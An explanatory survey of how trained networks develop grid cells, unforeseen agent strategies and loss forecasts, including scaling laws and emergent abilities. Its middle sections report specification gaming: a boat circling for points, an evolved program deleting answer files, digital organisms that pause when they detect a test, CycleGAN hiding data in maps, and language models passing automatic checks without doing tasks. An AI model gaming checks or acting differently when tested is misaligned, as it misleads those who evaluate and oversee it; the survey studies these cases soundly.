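In the same year, *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino and colleagues, DeepMind) reported grid-like units in a larger network that learned to navigate by reinforcement learning. The units appeared in a layer trained with heavy dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the field, notes a concern that these units may be no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Smoothing turns noise into blobs of similar size, and some arrangements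 of blobs will look like a lattice by chance. The units therefore need to be compared with an untrained control of this kind, as the face unit did.

### What the hexagons depended on

Tracking a position means adding each small movement to the previous position, which requires storing only two numbers, x and y. A lattice is not obviously necessary, so if networks develop hexagonal patterns anyway, something else must favour them.

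One possible cause is the form of output that a network is trained to produce. Sorscher and colleagues trained networks to output the activity of simulated place cells instead of two coordinates. A place cell fires when an animal is near one particular spot. The researchers gave each simulated cell a central bump of activity surrounded by a ring where activity fell below its usual level, a shape they made by subtracting a wide bell curve from a narrow one. According to the review, their network developed hexagonal grid cells with aligned axes.

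Their theory explains why the ring matters. Any pattern of activity across a floor is a sum of waves with different spacings. If the narrow curve has width σ₁ and the wide one σ₂, the strength of the wave with frequency f is

exp(−σ₁²f²/2) − exp(−σ₂²f²/2)

With widths of 10 and 20 centimetres, this is zero for very long waves, greatest for waves about 65 centimetres apart, and small again for very short ones. A network with limited capacity does best by encoding the strongest waves. Three sets of waves with the same spacing, running at 60 degrees to one another, add up to a hexagonal lattice. According to the theory, this combination is best if the units cannot have negative activity. Without the ring, only the first term remains. It is greatest for the longest waves, so no particular spacing stands out.

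*No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested how general such results were by training thousands of networks to track position with different architectures, forms of output and other settings. Most learned the task, but few developed grid-like units. Hexagonal patterns depended on particular design choices, especially place cells with the surrounding ring and suitable widths for the curves. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that real place cells do not have this shape and that the width the builders chose fixed the spacing of the grid. They concluded that such networks are better evidence of their builders' choices than of what the brain optimises.

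Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argued that their earlier theory had specified when hexagons should appear, and that the new experiments agreed with it. Hexagons appeared reliably under the right conditions, and many of the failures came from networks for which the theory predicted none.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since both accept that learning to track position does not produce hexagons by itself and that the form of the output matters a great deal. The reply defends the theory convincingly, because a theory is better if it can predict when an effect will fail. It is less convincing on the broader claim that navigation explains grid cells, because the theory attributes the hexagons to the place cells' shape and the ban on negative activity.

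Other work also attributes the hexagons to something other than the tracking task. The review reports that objectives rewarding only a good encoding of position, without tracking movement, produce hexagonal grid cells, and that adding path integration aligns their axes. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) obtained hexagons in several types of network by rescaling the velocity input so that a movement of a given length changed the network's activity equally in every direction. The paper describes this rescaling as crucial. This requirement is more natural than the ring, but the builders still imposed it.

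### Telling task, data and design apart

Researchers cannot tell where a network's structure came from by studying that network alone, because it has only one task, one set of data and one design. They have to change one of these while holding the others fixed as far as possible.

| Suspected source | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Architecture, form of the output and starting weights | Every network that does the task well has the structure |
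| The data | The statistics of the training data | The structure changes with them, and a method without a network can also find it |
| The design | A choice that makes little difference to performance | The structure appears or disappears |

The task and the data are hard to separate completely, because the training examples partly determine what a network must do to perform the task well. Suppose the lamps in the invented network always lit up from left to right. At least six would be lit exactly when the sixth was, so a network could answer perfectly by checking only that lamp. Counting would be useful only if the examples included other patterns.

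Word analogies meet the test for data, since vectors made from counts also have them. But design matters too, because when Karkada and colleagues started from the same word counts each time, the score ranged from 8.4 to 66.3 per cent depending on how they treated rare pairs. The regularities were in the text, but recovering them by addition depended on the choice of measure.

The hexagons depended on the networks' design and not just on the task, since most of the thousands of networks that learned to track position did so without them. They may still be relevant to biology, because brains have a design too. If animals' place cells had the shape that the networks needed to produce hexagons, that shape would be part of the explanation for animals' grid cells. But the evidence for it would have to come from recordings of animals, because choosing the shape on the grounds that it produces grid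 cells would be circular.

This kind of test has to include failed runs. If a group tries many settings and publishes only the one that produced hexagons, readers will think the network developed them spontaneously. Results from thousands of runs, including the failures, would show readers how much the hexagons depend on the settings.

Cueva and Wei suggested a similar experiment on rats, raising them entirely in a square enclosure. Laboratory rats have usually experienced spaces of several shapes, while each network had been trained in only one. If the rats developed square grids, their experience would be shaping the pattern. If the grids were still hexagonal, the cause would more likely be the brain's structure.

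## What unforeseen ways of reaching their goals did systems find?

Some game-playing programs and simulated robots surprised their builders by reaching the goal in a way nobody had planned. Others surprised them by collecting points without reaching the goal.

### Rewarding results and not methods

Builders usually train such programs by reinforcement learning, the method Facebook used on its negotiating bots. At each step the program, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected value of

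r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so early rewards count for more than late ones.

A reinforcement learning agent learns only from the rewards that follow its actions, whereas a translation network is given the correct next piece of the sentence at every step of its training. Suppose a simulated robot gets one point for reaching a door, whether it walks, crawls or rolls there. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, a point 100 steps away is worth 0.37 and a point 50 steps away is worth 0.61, so training favours the fastest method the simulator allows. If a mistake in the simulated physics lets the robot slide through a wall, doing so may be the best policy.

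The builder therefore has to define success but does not have to know how to achieve it. This is the main attraction of reinforcement learning and also why the results can be surprising.

In two-sided games, an agent can train against copies of itself, a method called self-play. Its opponent is then always about as good as it is, and the builders need no human examples. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon had already reached a high level at backgammon this way in the 1990s, although it relied on hand-designed input features.

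### The tunnel in Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and scores points for each brick the ball knocks out. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published DQN, an agent that learned this game and 48 others from the screen pixels and the score. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that DQN had learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and knocked them out from there. They called such strategies "surprisingly far-sighted".

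DQN's training looks only one step ahead at a time. The network estimates Q(s, a), the discounted total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. Training moves each estimate towards

r + γ × (the highest Q in the next situation)

Suppose that breaking through the wall in Breakout leads to rewards worth 10 and that the discount factor γ is 0.99. Ignoring the points for bricks along the way, the state one step before the breakthrough is worth 9.9, the one before that about 9.8, and so on back to the first brick. *Graying the black box* (2016) found this pattern in a trained agent, whose value estimate rose gradually as fewer bricks remained in the tunnel. On a t-SNE map of the agent's activations, a few clusters corresponded to digging on the left side, and once the agent entered them, it did not leave until the tunnel was finished. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*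 (2017) reported similar behaviour in an agent that switched into a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

However, an agent that keeps sending the ball to the same place will also dig a tunnel there, even if it has no general tendency to aim at tunnels. *ToyBox* (2018) tested the two explanations by editing the game. It removed every brick but one from a column, leaving a nearly finished tunnel, and repeated this for every brick on the board. An agent that aimed at tunnels should have hit the last brick quickly wherever it was. Instead, the agents sent the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like. One trained for 10 million steps favoured the right side, and one trained for 50 million favoured the centre column.

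*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) tested the evidence from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's output. One map had highlighted the tunnel, but when the researchers moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighting did not move with it.

Agents that play Breakout well tend to fail when the game changes slightly. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018), an agent that scored over 400 points on the normal game never scored more than 3 on variants with the same dynamics. *Schema Networks* (2017) reported that shifting the paddle was enough to make an agent of the same type play badly. *Toybox* (2019) varied the ball's starting angle, and one agent, from an unlucky training run, averaged less than 2 points in every trial. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*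 (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of Atari games. Unlike people, the agents did much worse on these versions.

Most of these tests used newer agents than DQN, so they do not show directly what the 2015 agent had learned. That agent did dig tunnels, which raised its score. But calling this a far-sighted strategy suggests a skill that would carry over to a different board, which the later agents mostly lacked.

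### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points and try to surround territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was so unusual that commentators first took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position to win the game.

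After the match, Google wrote that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. The figure came from AlphaGo's calculations. DeepMind had first trained one of its networks to predict human experts' moves, and this network gives a probability for every legal move. About 325 points were still empty, so a player choosing one at random would have been about 30 times as likely to play the move.

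A low probability does not make a move good, since most terrible moves are improbable too. AlphaGo found the move by combining the human-move network with a search through possible continuations. The search repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total tries) / (1 + tries of this move)

Here Q is the average rating of the positions the search has reached through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and c is a constant. This formula is from AlphaGo's successor, whose designers describe this step as almost identical to AlphaGo's.

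The search can lead the program to play a move to which the network gave a low probability. Suppose, for example, that c is 1, the search has made 10,000 tries, and half of them went to a move with a P of 0.3. The second term for that move has shrunk to 0.3 × 100 / 5,001, or 0.006. For an untried move with a P of 0.0001, the term is 0.0001 × 100, or 0.01. If the Q values are equal, the search now tries the improbable move. If the resulting positions look good, Q rises and the search keeps returning to the move. The program plays the move it has tried most often.

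*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* also concludes that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome its low probability. Training and search both involve random choices, so a version of AlphaGo retrained from scratch might not have played it.

The 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play AlphaGo's move 37 does not support the claim by Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo in 2015, that no experienced human player would ever have made it (*The story of AlphaGo*, Google Arts & Culture). Lee won the fourth game with the help of his move 78, and Google gave that move the same chance. Either Lee did something extremely rare, or the network's lowest probabilities were too low for a player of his strength.

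### Openings found and abandoned

AlphaGo had started from human games, so its unusual moves were departures from a human style. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They gave it the rules, including the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, and a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A single network, which started with random parameters, rated positions and suggested moves.

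Self-play supplied all the training data. In each position the search improved on the network's suggestions, and training then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result of the game, v is the network's prediction of it, the p's are the network's probabilities for the moves, and the π's are the search's improved probabilities. (A further small term penalised large weights.) The better network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from.

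After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. It also rediscovered several joseki, the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners. After ten hours its favourite corner sequence was still weak. After 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which is common among professionals, but it later switched to a new variation. Silver and colleagues report that it eventually preferred previously unknown joseki variants.

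Self-play makes this sort of change likely, because a corner sequence remains common only while it works against the current version of the program, and that version keeps improving. Human joseki had survived centuries of play, but the reward did not favour them for that reason.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute its strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Another match gives this explanation some support. A larger AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but had started from human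 games and used some hand-designed features. However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the human games from that of the features.

The new openings were the kind of discovery the researchers had wanted the program to make for itself. They were surprised that it took only 36 hours to overtake the version that had beaten Lee, and that it was slow to understand ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, which are among the first things human players learn. The field's expectations about the training process are better documented. Earlier publications had suggested that self-play might make a program's strength oscillate or cause it to forget what it had learned, but neither happened.

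### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained by self-play in a game with simulated physics. Two teams of one to three agents play in a space with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. The agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

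A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the objects. On every later step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents get no points directly for using boxes or ramps, and they lose 10 points if they go too far outside the play area.

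Baker and colleagues observed up to six strategies in succession.

| Training games | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| After about 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| After 75 million more | Seekers move ramps to the shelters and jump in |
| After 10 million more | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
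| After 380 million in total | Seekers "surf" to the shelters on top of boxes |
| Later still | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

Each strategy makes the next one useful. Seekers have little use for a ramp until hiders start building shelters, and hiders have no reason to lock the ramps away until seekers start using them. The researchers did not have to design this series of tasks, because each team's progress changed the other team's problem.

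Box surfing was possible because agents in the simulator could apply a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground. A seeker could climb a locked ramp, step onto a box, grab it and push itself forward, and the box would move with it. The seeker could then ride the box to a shelter and jump in.

The researchers had "originally believed" that locking the ramps would be the last stage, and were surprised when two more followed. Although they reported this belief afterwards, it is unusually clear evidence that they had not foreseen box surfing or the defence against it. They may have formed the belief after watching the four earlier stages appear, so it does not show that they had predicted those. But they had put lockable boxes and movable ramps into the game and given the hiders time to use them, so they had evidently thought of shelters, and probably of ramps as a way in.

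The number of stages that appeared depended on the scale of the training. The standard setup used a batch size of 64,000, so each update of the parameters drew on 64,000 short stretches of play, and it took 34 hours to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps. Half that batch size worked almost as well per game played, but training with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never succeeded. During training, a second network used information about the whole game to estimate how well each agent was doing. When the researchers restricted this network to the information available to the agent, the agents never got beyond using ramps.

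Variety in the games mattered too.

| Conditions in the training games | Strategies that appeared |
|---|---|
| Team sizes, objects, starting positions and walls all vary | 6 |
| One agent per team, the rest as above | 6 |
| Team sizes, objects and positions vary, but there are no walls | 4 |
| One agent per team and no walls | 2 |

Researchers who left out the walls, or stopped after 200 million games, would have seen only four strategies and might reasonably have concluded there were no others.

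In another version of the game, Baker and colleagues scattered food around the middle of the space and rewarded the hiders for keeping it from the seekers. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move and walled them in with boxes, which the researchers called "completely surprising". This is a better example of a failed prediction than box surfing, because the researchers had designed the game to produce a particular behaviour and got a different one. The strategy also didn't rely on a flaw in the game's physics.

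The agents' skills were fairly narrow, as in Breakout. The researchers trained them further on each of five new tasks, such as putting boxes on marked sites, that used the same kinds of objects. Hide-and-seek experience helped on three of the five, but only slightly. On the tasks that involved moving objects, agents from the last stage did about as well as agents from the first stage, which had not yet used tools. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the game more easily than they could reuse their skills.

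### A boat that never finished the race

Box surfing still helped the seekers find the hiders, which was the purpose of the reward. In other cases, systems earned reward without achieving its purpose. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. Clark and Amodei write that they had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

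The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

A boat can score more by staying in the lagoon than by racing. Suppose a boat passes 30 targets in a two-minute race, while a boat in the lagoon hits three every ten seconds, or 36 in the same time. Racing would score higher only if finishing earned enough points to make up the difference. OpenAI says the same problem can arise wherever people cannot specify exactly what they want and reward something easier to measure.

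### Cases from digital evolution

Researchers in digital evolution had been having similar experiences for decades. In digital evolution, a computer copies candidate designs or programs with random changes and keeps the better ones for the next round. It scores them with a formula called the fitness function, which plays much the same role as the reward in reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gathers first-hand accounts of results that surprised the researchers involved.

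| What the researchers wanted | What they measured | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that walk | Average speed over ten seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over |
| Simulated creatures that jump | How high the block that started lowest got off the ground | A heavy head on a long pole, which somersaulted |
| A repaired sorting program | Whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
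| Programs with the correct output | Difference from answers stored in files | A program that deleted the files, after which every candidate got a perfect score |
| Gentle braking for aircraft landing on a ship | Simulated stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot | Forces so large that the computer sometimes recorded them as zero |

The jumping experiment shows how hard it can be to close a loophole. The researcher had first measured the height of the creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. To prevent this, he switched to measuring the height of the block that started lowest, and the somersaulting pole evolved instead.

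In another experiment, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each new mutant's speed in a separate test and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed constant for a while and then began to rise, because the test always used the same inputs and organisms had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received them. Any mutant that happened to do this passed, without having to understand that it was being tested, and its fast descendants took over. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, organisms evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so some of them still passed.

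In a few cases, the system found a valid solution to the problem as stated, without using a loophole. Researchers working with a simulated six-legged robot searched for the fastest way to walk for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot could not walk with no foot ever touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

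The collection cannot show how common such surprises are, because Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes and published 32 of the 90 they received as a "greatest hits" selection. They also warn about hindsight bias. The people who ran the experiments supplied the accounts and are well placed to report their own surprise, but none of them recorded a forecast that others could check.

### Details hidden in a map

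Ordinary training objectives have loopholes too. CycleGAN, a system from 2017, converts pictures of one type into another, such as aerial photographs into maps, without needing matching pairs to learn from. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Two further networks learn to tell generated pictures from real ones, and F and G train to produce pictures that pass. The loss also includes the term

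‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

which is small if a picture converted to the other type and back comes out unchanged. The idea was that a map could lead back to the right photograph only if it showed what was in the photograph.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. When they used it to convert a new photograph into a map and back, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although that part of the map looked solid grey. They increased the map's contrast and found faint variations in the grey that real maps lacked.

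Many different photographs correspond to the same map, because maps do not record the colour of roofs or the position of every tree. If F produced only an ordinary map, G could not restore these details and the loss would be higher. But the loss does not penalise faint variations in the map, as long as it still passes for a real one. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. If F could raise any of them by one level out of 256, a change too small to see, the pattern of raised numbers could carry up to 196,608 bits, or about 25 kilobytes, which is enough for a compressed copy of a photograph of that size.

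Chu and colleagues tested this explanation by damaging the maps. Random noise of only three levels out of 256 changed the reconstructed photographs almost as much as any noise could, and so did saving the map as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail. Smoother noise, spread over neighbouring pixels, had little effect. The information about the photograph was therefore mostly in the fine variations rather than in the visible map.

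"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" also reports an experiment that altered the hidden signal. The researchers pasted a tree onto a grass field in the photograph, converted the edited picture into a map, and recorded how the map had changed. They did the same with a tree in a different place. When they added both changes to the original map, G, the network that turns maps into photographs, produced a photograph with both trees.

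These variations are closely related to the adversarial examples that fool image networks. Training F amounts to searching for such changes, and training G makes G more responsive to them. Chu and colleagues found that, as training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to produce a chosen photograph.

The designers had not specified the hidden code, and it went against the purpose of the loss. Chu and colleagues write that it is less surprising than it first seems, because the system could not have met the round-trip requirement with ordinary maps alone. They propose adding a channel to the map where F could store the missing details openly.

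### Expected in general but not in detail

Whether these results were unpredicted depends on how specifically one describes them. Nobody seems to have foreseen the lagoon in CoastRunners, but researchers had long known that programs could score well without doing what their builders wanted. The falling creatures, for example, date from 1994. Lehman and colleagues write that a mismatch between what researchers intended to select and what they selected is probably the most common surprise in their field. Amodei and others discussed the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016, six months before OpenAI's post about the boat.

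Builders remove the loopholes they know about, so the ones that remain are mostly those that nobody has noticed. A competent team will therefore tend to be surprised by each exploit, even if it was confident that there would be some.

Some instances were much easier to foresee than others. Anyone who knew that the targets in CoastRunners reappeared, and that the score did not depend on progress, could have asked whether circling would earn a high score. A case from 2018 would have been harder to foresee. Researchers in Freiburg evolved an agent to play the Atari game Q*bert, and it completed the first level in a particular sequence, after which the game failed to move on and kept awarding points. The agent raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues report that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the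 bug.

Strategies that do the intended task can also be hard to foresee, because the system may be better at the task than its designers. DeepMind built AlphaGo to find better moves than people do, so it wanted strong, unfamiliar moves. But anyone who could reliably predict AlphaGo's moves could play Go as well as AlphaGo. The builders of a program that plays better than any human should therefore be able to predict that it will win, but should not expect to know which moves it will use.

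The case of the trapped seekers differs from the earlier ones because the researchers had predicted a specific behaviour and were wrong. They understood the rules, had written the reward themselves, and had found in the main game that agents were very good at exploiting small inaccuracies in the simulator. They still did not foresee that the hiders would protect the food by locking up the seekers.

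The same pattern continues in language models of 2025 and 2026, which developers often train by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. Developers expect some models to pass the checks without doing the task, but usually discover the method only after a model has used it.

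## Can new capabilities be forecast?

Few of the builders described so far wrote down a forecast that others could check. Developers of large language models now routinely make numerical forecasts, because a large training run costs too much to repeat if the result disappoints. They can predict a model's loss closely, and its score on an existing test less reliably. These forecasts don't cover abilities that nobody has thought to test, because there is no score to predict.

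Dates are harder to predict than scores because they also depend on who invents what and who pays for it. In 2014 the magazine Wired asked Rémi Coulom, author of one of the strongest Go programs of the time, when a program would beat a top professional without a head start. He guessed ten years and added that he did not like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui the following year and Lee Sedol in March 2016. DeepMind wrote in its AlphaGo paper that people had thought such a win at least a decade away, which matches Coulom's guess, but it wrote this after the program had won. Coulom knew the existing programs as well as anyone, but AlphaGo added neural networks to the kind of search they used, and a trend in past results cannot reflect a method that nobody has yet made work.

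### Loss falls along a smooth curve

The case for forecasting began with much simpler quantities. At Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of the same data, roughly doubling the amount each time. In all four fields, the error on new examples followed a power law:

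error = α × m^β

where m is the number of training examples and α and β are constants fitted to the results. For translation, β was about −0.128. Doubling the data therefore multiplies the error by 2^−0.128, or 0.92, and halving the error takes about 225 times as much data. Earlier theory had predicted a power law too, but with a β of −0.5 or −1. At −0.5, four times the data would have been enough. The researchers had to measure the exponent because no theory gave the right one. Better architectures lowered the whole curve but did not seem to make it steeper.

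Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found similar curves at OpenAI for language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. If a model has enough data, its loss depends on its number of parameters N as

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a model with a billion parameters and 1.99 for a model with ten billion, more parameters than any model the researchers had trained. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 9 and 14 per cent for the correct next token. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95.

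The formula cannot hold for ever, because it lets the loss approach zero, and even a perfect model could not predict every word that a person writes next. Newer formulas add a floor:

loss = L* + α × C^β

Here L* is the floor, the loss that no amount of training can remove, and C is compute, the total amount of arithmetic in the training run. Including a floor can make predictions much more accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas to the five smallest models in a public series and predicted the loss of larger ones, up to 12 billion parameters, on a standard text test. The average error was 22 per cent without a floor and 6 or 10 per cent with one, depending on which version of the data the models were trained on.

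Current methods predict the whole course of a training run. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, from Meta. If runs of different sizes use the same number of tokens per parameter and suitable settings, their loss curves have nearly the same shape after rescaling. A forecaster can take the shape from small runs, use the power law to predict a large run's final loss, and rescale the shape to match. Using models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters, the researchers predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 per cent at every stage of training. This is a short extrapolation, since by their formula the 7-billion-parameter model needed only about three times as much compute as the largest model in the fit.

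Such precision also depends on careful choices that papers do not always report. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling, 45 of which used a power law. Most left out details needed to reproduce the fit, and changing such details can change a study's conclusions.

### Sudden jumps on known tests

You cannot tell from a low loss whether a model can add. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three-digit addition. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8 per cent right, and the version with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

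Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, a definition that differs from all three older senses of the word. They argued that nobody could predict these abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models' results. Their examples include answering questions in Persian, unscrambling words, and doing well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Some techniques followed the same pattern. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning before answering mathematical problems helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters, so a researcher who tried it on small models would have had good reason to abandon it.

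Experts can be misled when scores on a task do not improve with model size, as happened with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In the standard one-example test, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its builders suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which kept the one-directional design, later beat chance with 540 billion parameters.

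The size at which a jump occurs on a given task can differ between models. On one arithmetic test, the jump came at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and expect better data to lower the threshold for some abilities.

### Ten correct tokens in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent of one another, then

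chance of a correct answer = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

A model's score can stay near zero and then rise sharply even when the model improves steadily. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right, with errors independent of one another. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes an average of three of the five errors per answer but adds only 11 percentage points to the score. A further rise to 0.95 removes half as many errors and adds 49 points.

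Small tests make the effect worse. A model with a 0.001 chance of answering each question correctly will score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times in ten, so it appears to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wholly correct answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement as the models got larger. When they kept the strict scoring but used more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests, and found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two ways of scoring, exact match and multiple choice. They then created apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

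This explains much of the jump in three-digit addition. Suppose for simplicity that every answer has three digits and that the model gets each digit right independently. Scores of 8 and 80 per cent then correspond to 43 and 93 per cent accuracy per digit. That is still a large improvement, but the larger model is thirteen times the size of the smaller one, and no version of GPT-3 falls between them.

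The independence assumption is false, as the researchers say, because an error in one token often leads to others. But the explanation works for steps of reasoning as well as for tokens. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports near-zero scores on a set of Korean reasoning problems for all but the most heavily trained of 19 models. Trend lines fitted to the weaker models' accuracy at each step predicted the stronger models' accuracy on every step except the last, even though the last step in one group of problems was a simple division. Errors in the earlier steps had probably ruined the weaker models' final answers.

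Users often need an answer that is entirely correct, since a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless. A forecaster should therefore predict the smooth quantity and calculate the strict score from it. In the ten-token example, someone who saw the chance of getting each token right rise from 0.5 to 0.8 could have expected the strict score to rise sharply soon.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

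Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scoring could explain the jumps. They found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tests improved even while the models' scores were close to chance. But they pointed out that this improvement did not show at what model size the scores would rise, and that some jumps occurred on classification tests, where an answer is a single choice and errors cannot build up over a long string.

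Schaeffer and colleagues had an answer for LaMDA's multiple-choice results. Those jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the probabilities that a model gives to the options:

Brier score = Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ)²

where yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and pⱼ is the model's probability for option j. Lower is better.

However, a model's Brier score, where lower is better, can improve even if the model gets no better at identifying the right answer. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random and gives it a probability of 1 scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 always scores 0.75, even though it is no better at telling which option is right. A smooth curve on this measure may therefore show a model becoming less confident before it becomes more accurate.

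In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found evidence of a real threshold. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested them throughout training. Models with equal loss scored about equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size. Scores on eight tests improved from the start, but scores on the other four (two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems) stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exams, the probability of the correct option, a smooth measure, also stayed flat until then. The Brier score improved earlier, but the researchers did not count this as progress on the task.

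Once a threshold like this is known, a developer who can predict the loss can predict when the next model will cross it. But someone has to train a model past the threshold to find it. The value of 2.2 also applies only to models trained on similar text with the same tokens.

Chance differences between training runs can produce jumps too. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Runs of the same size differed only in random factors, such as the starting weights. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that handled the longer numbers well and a group that failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

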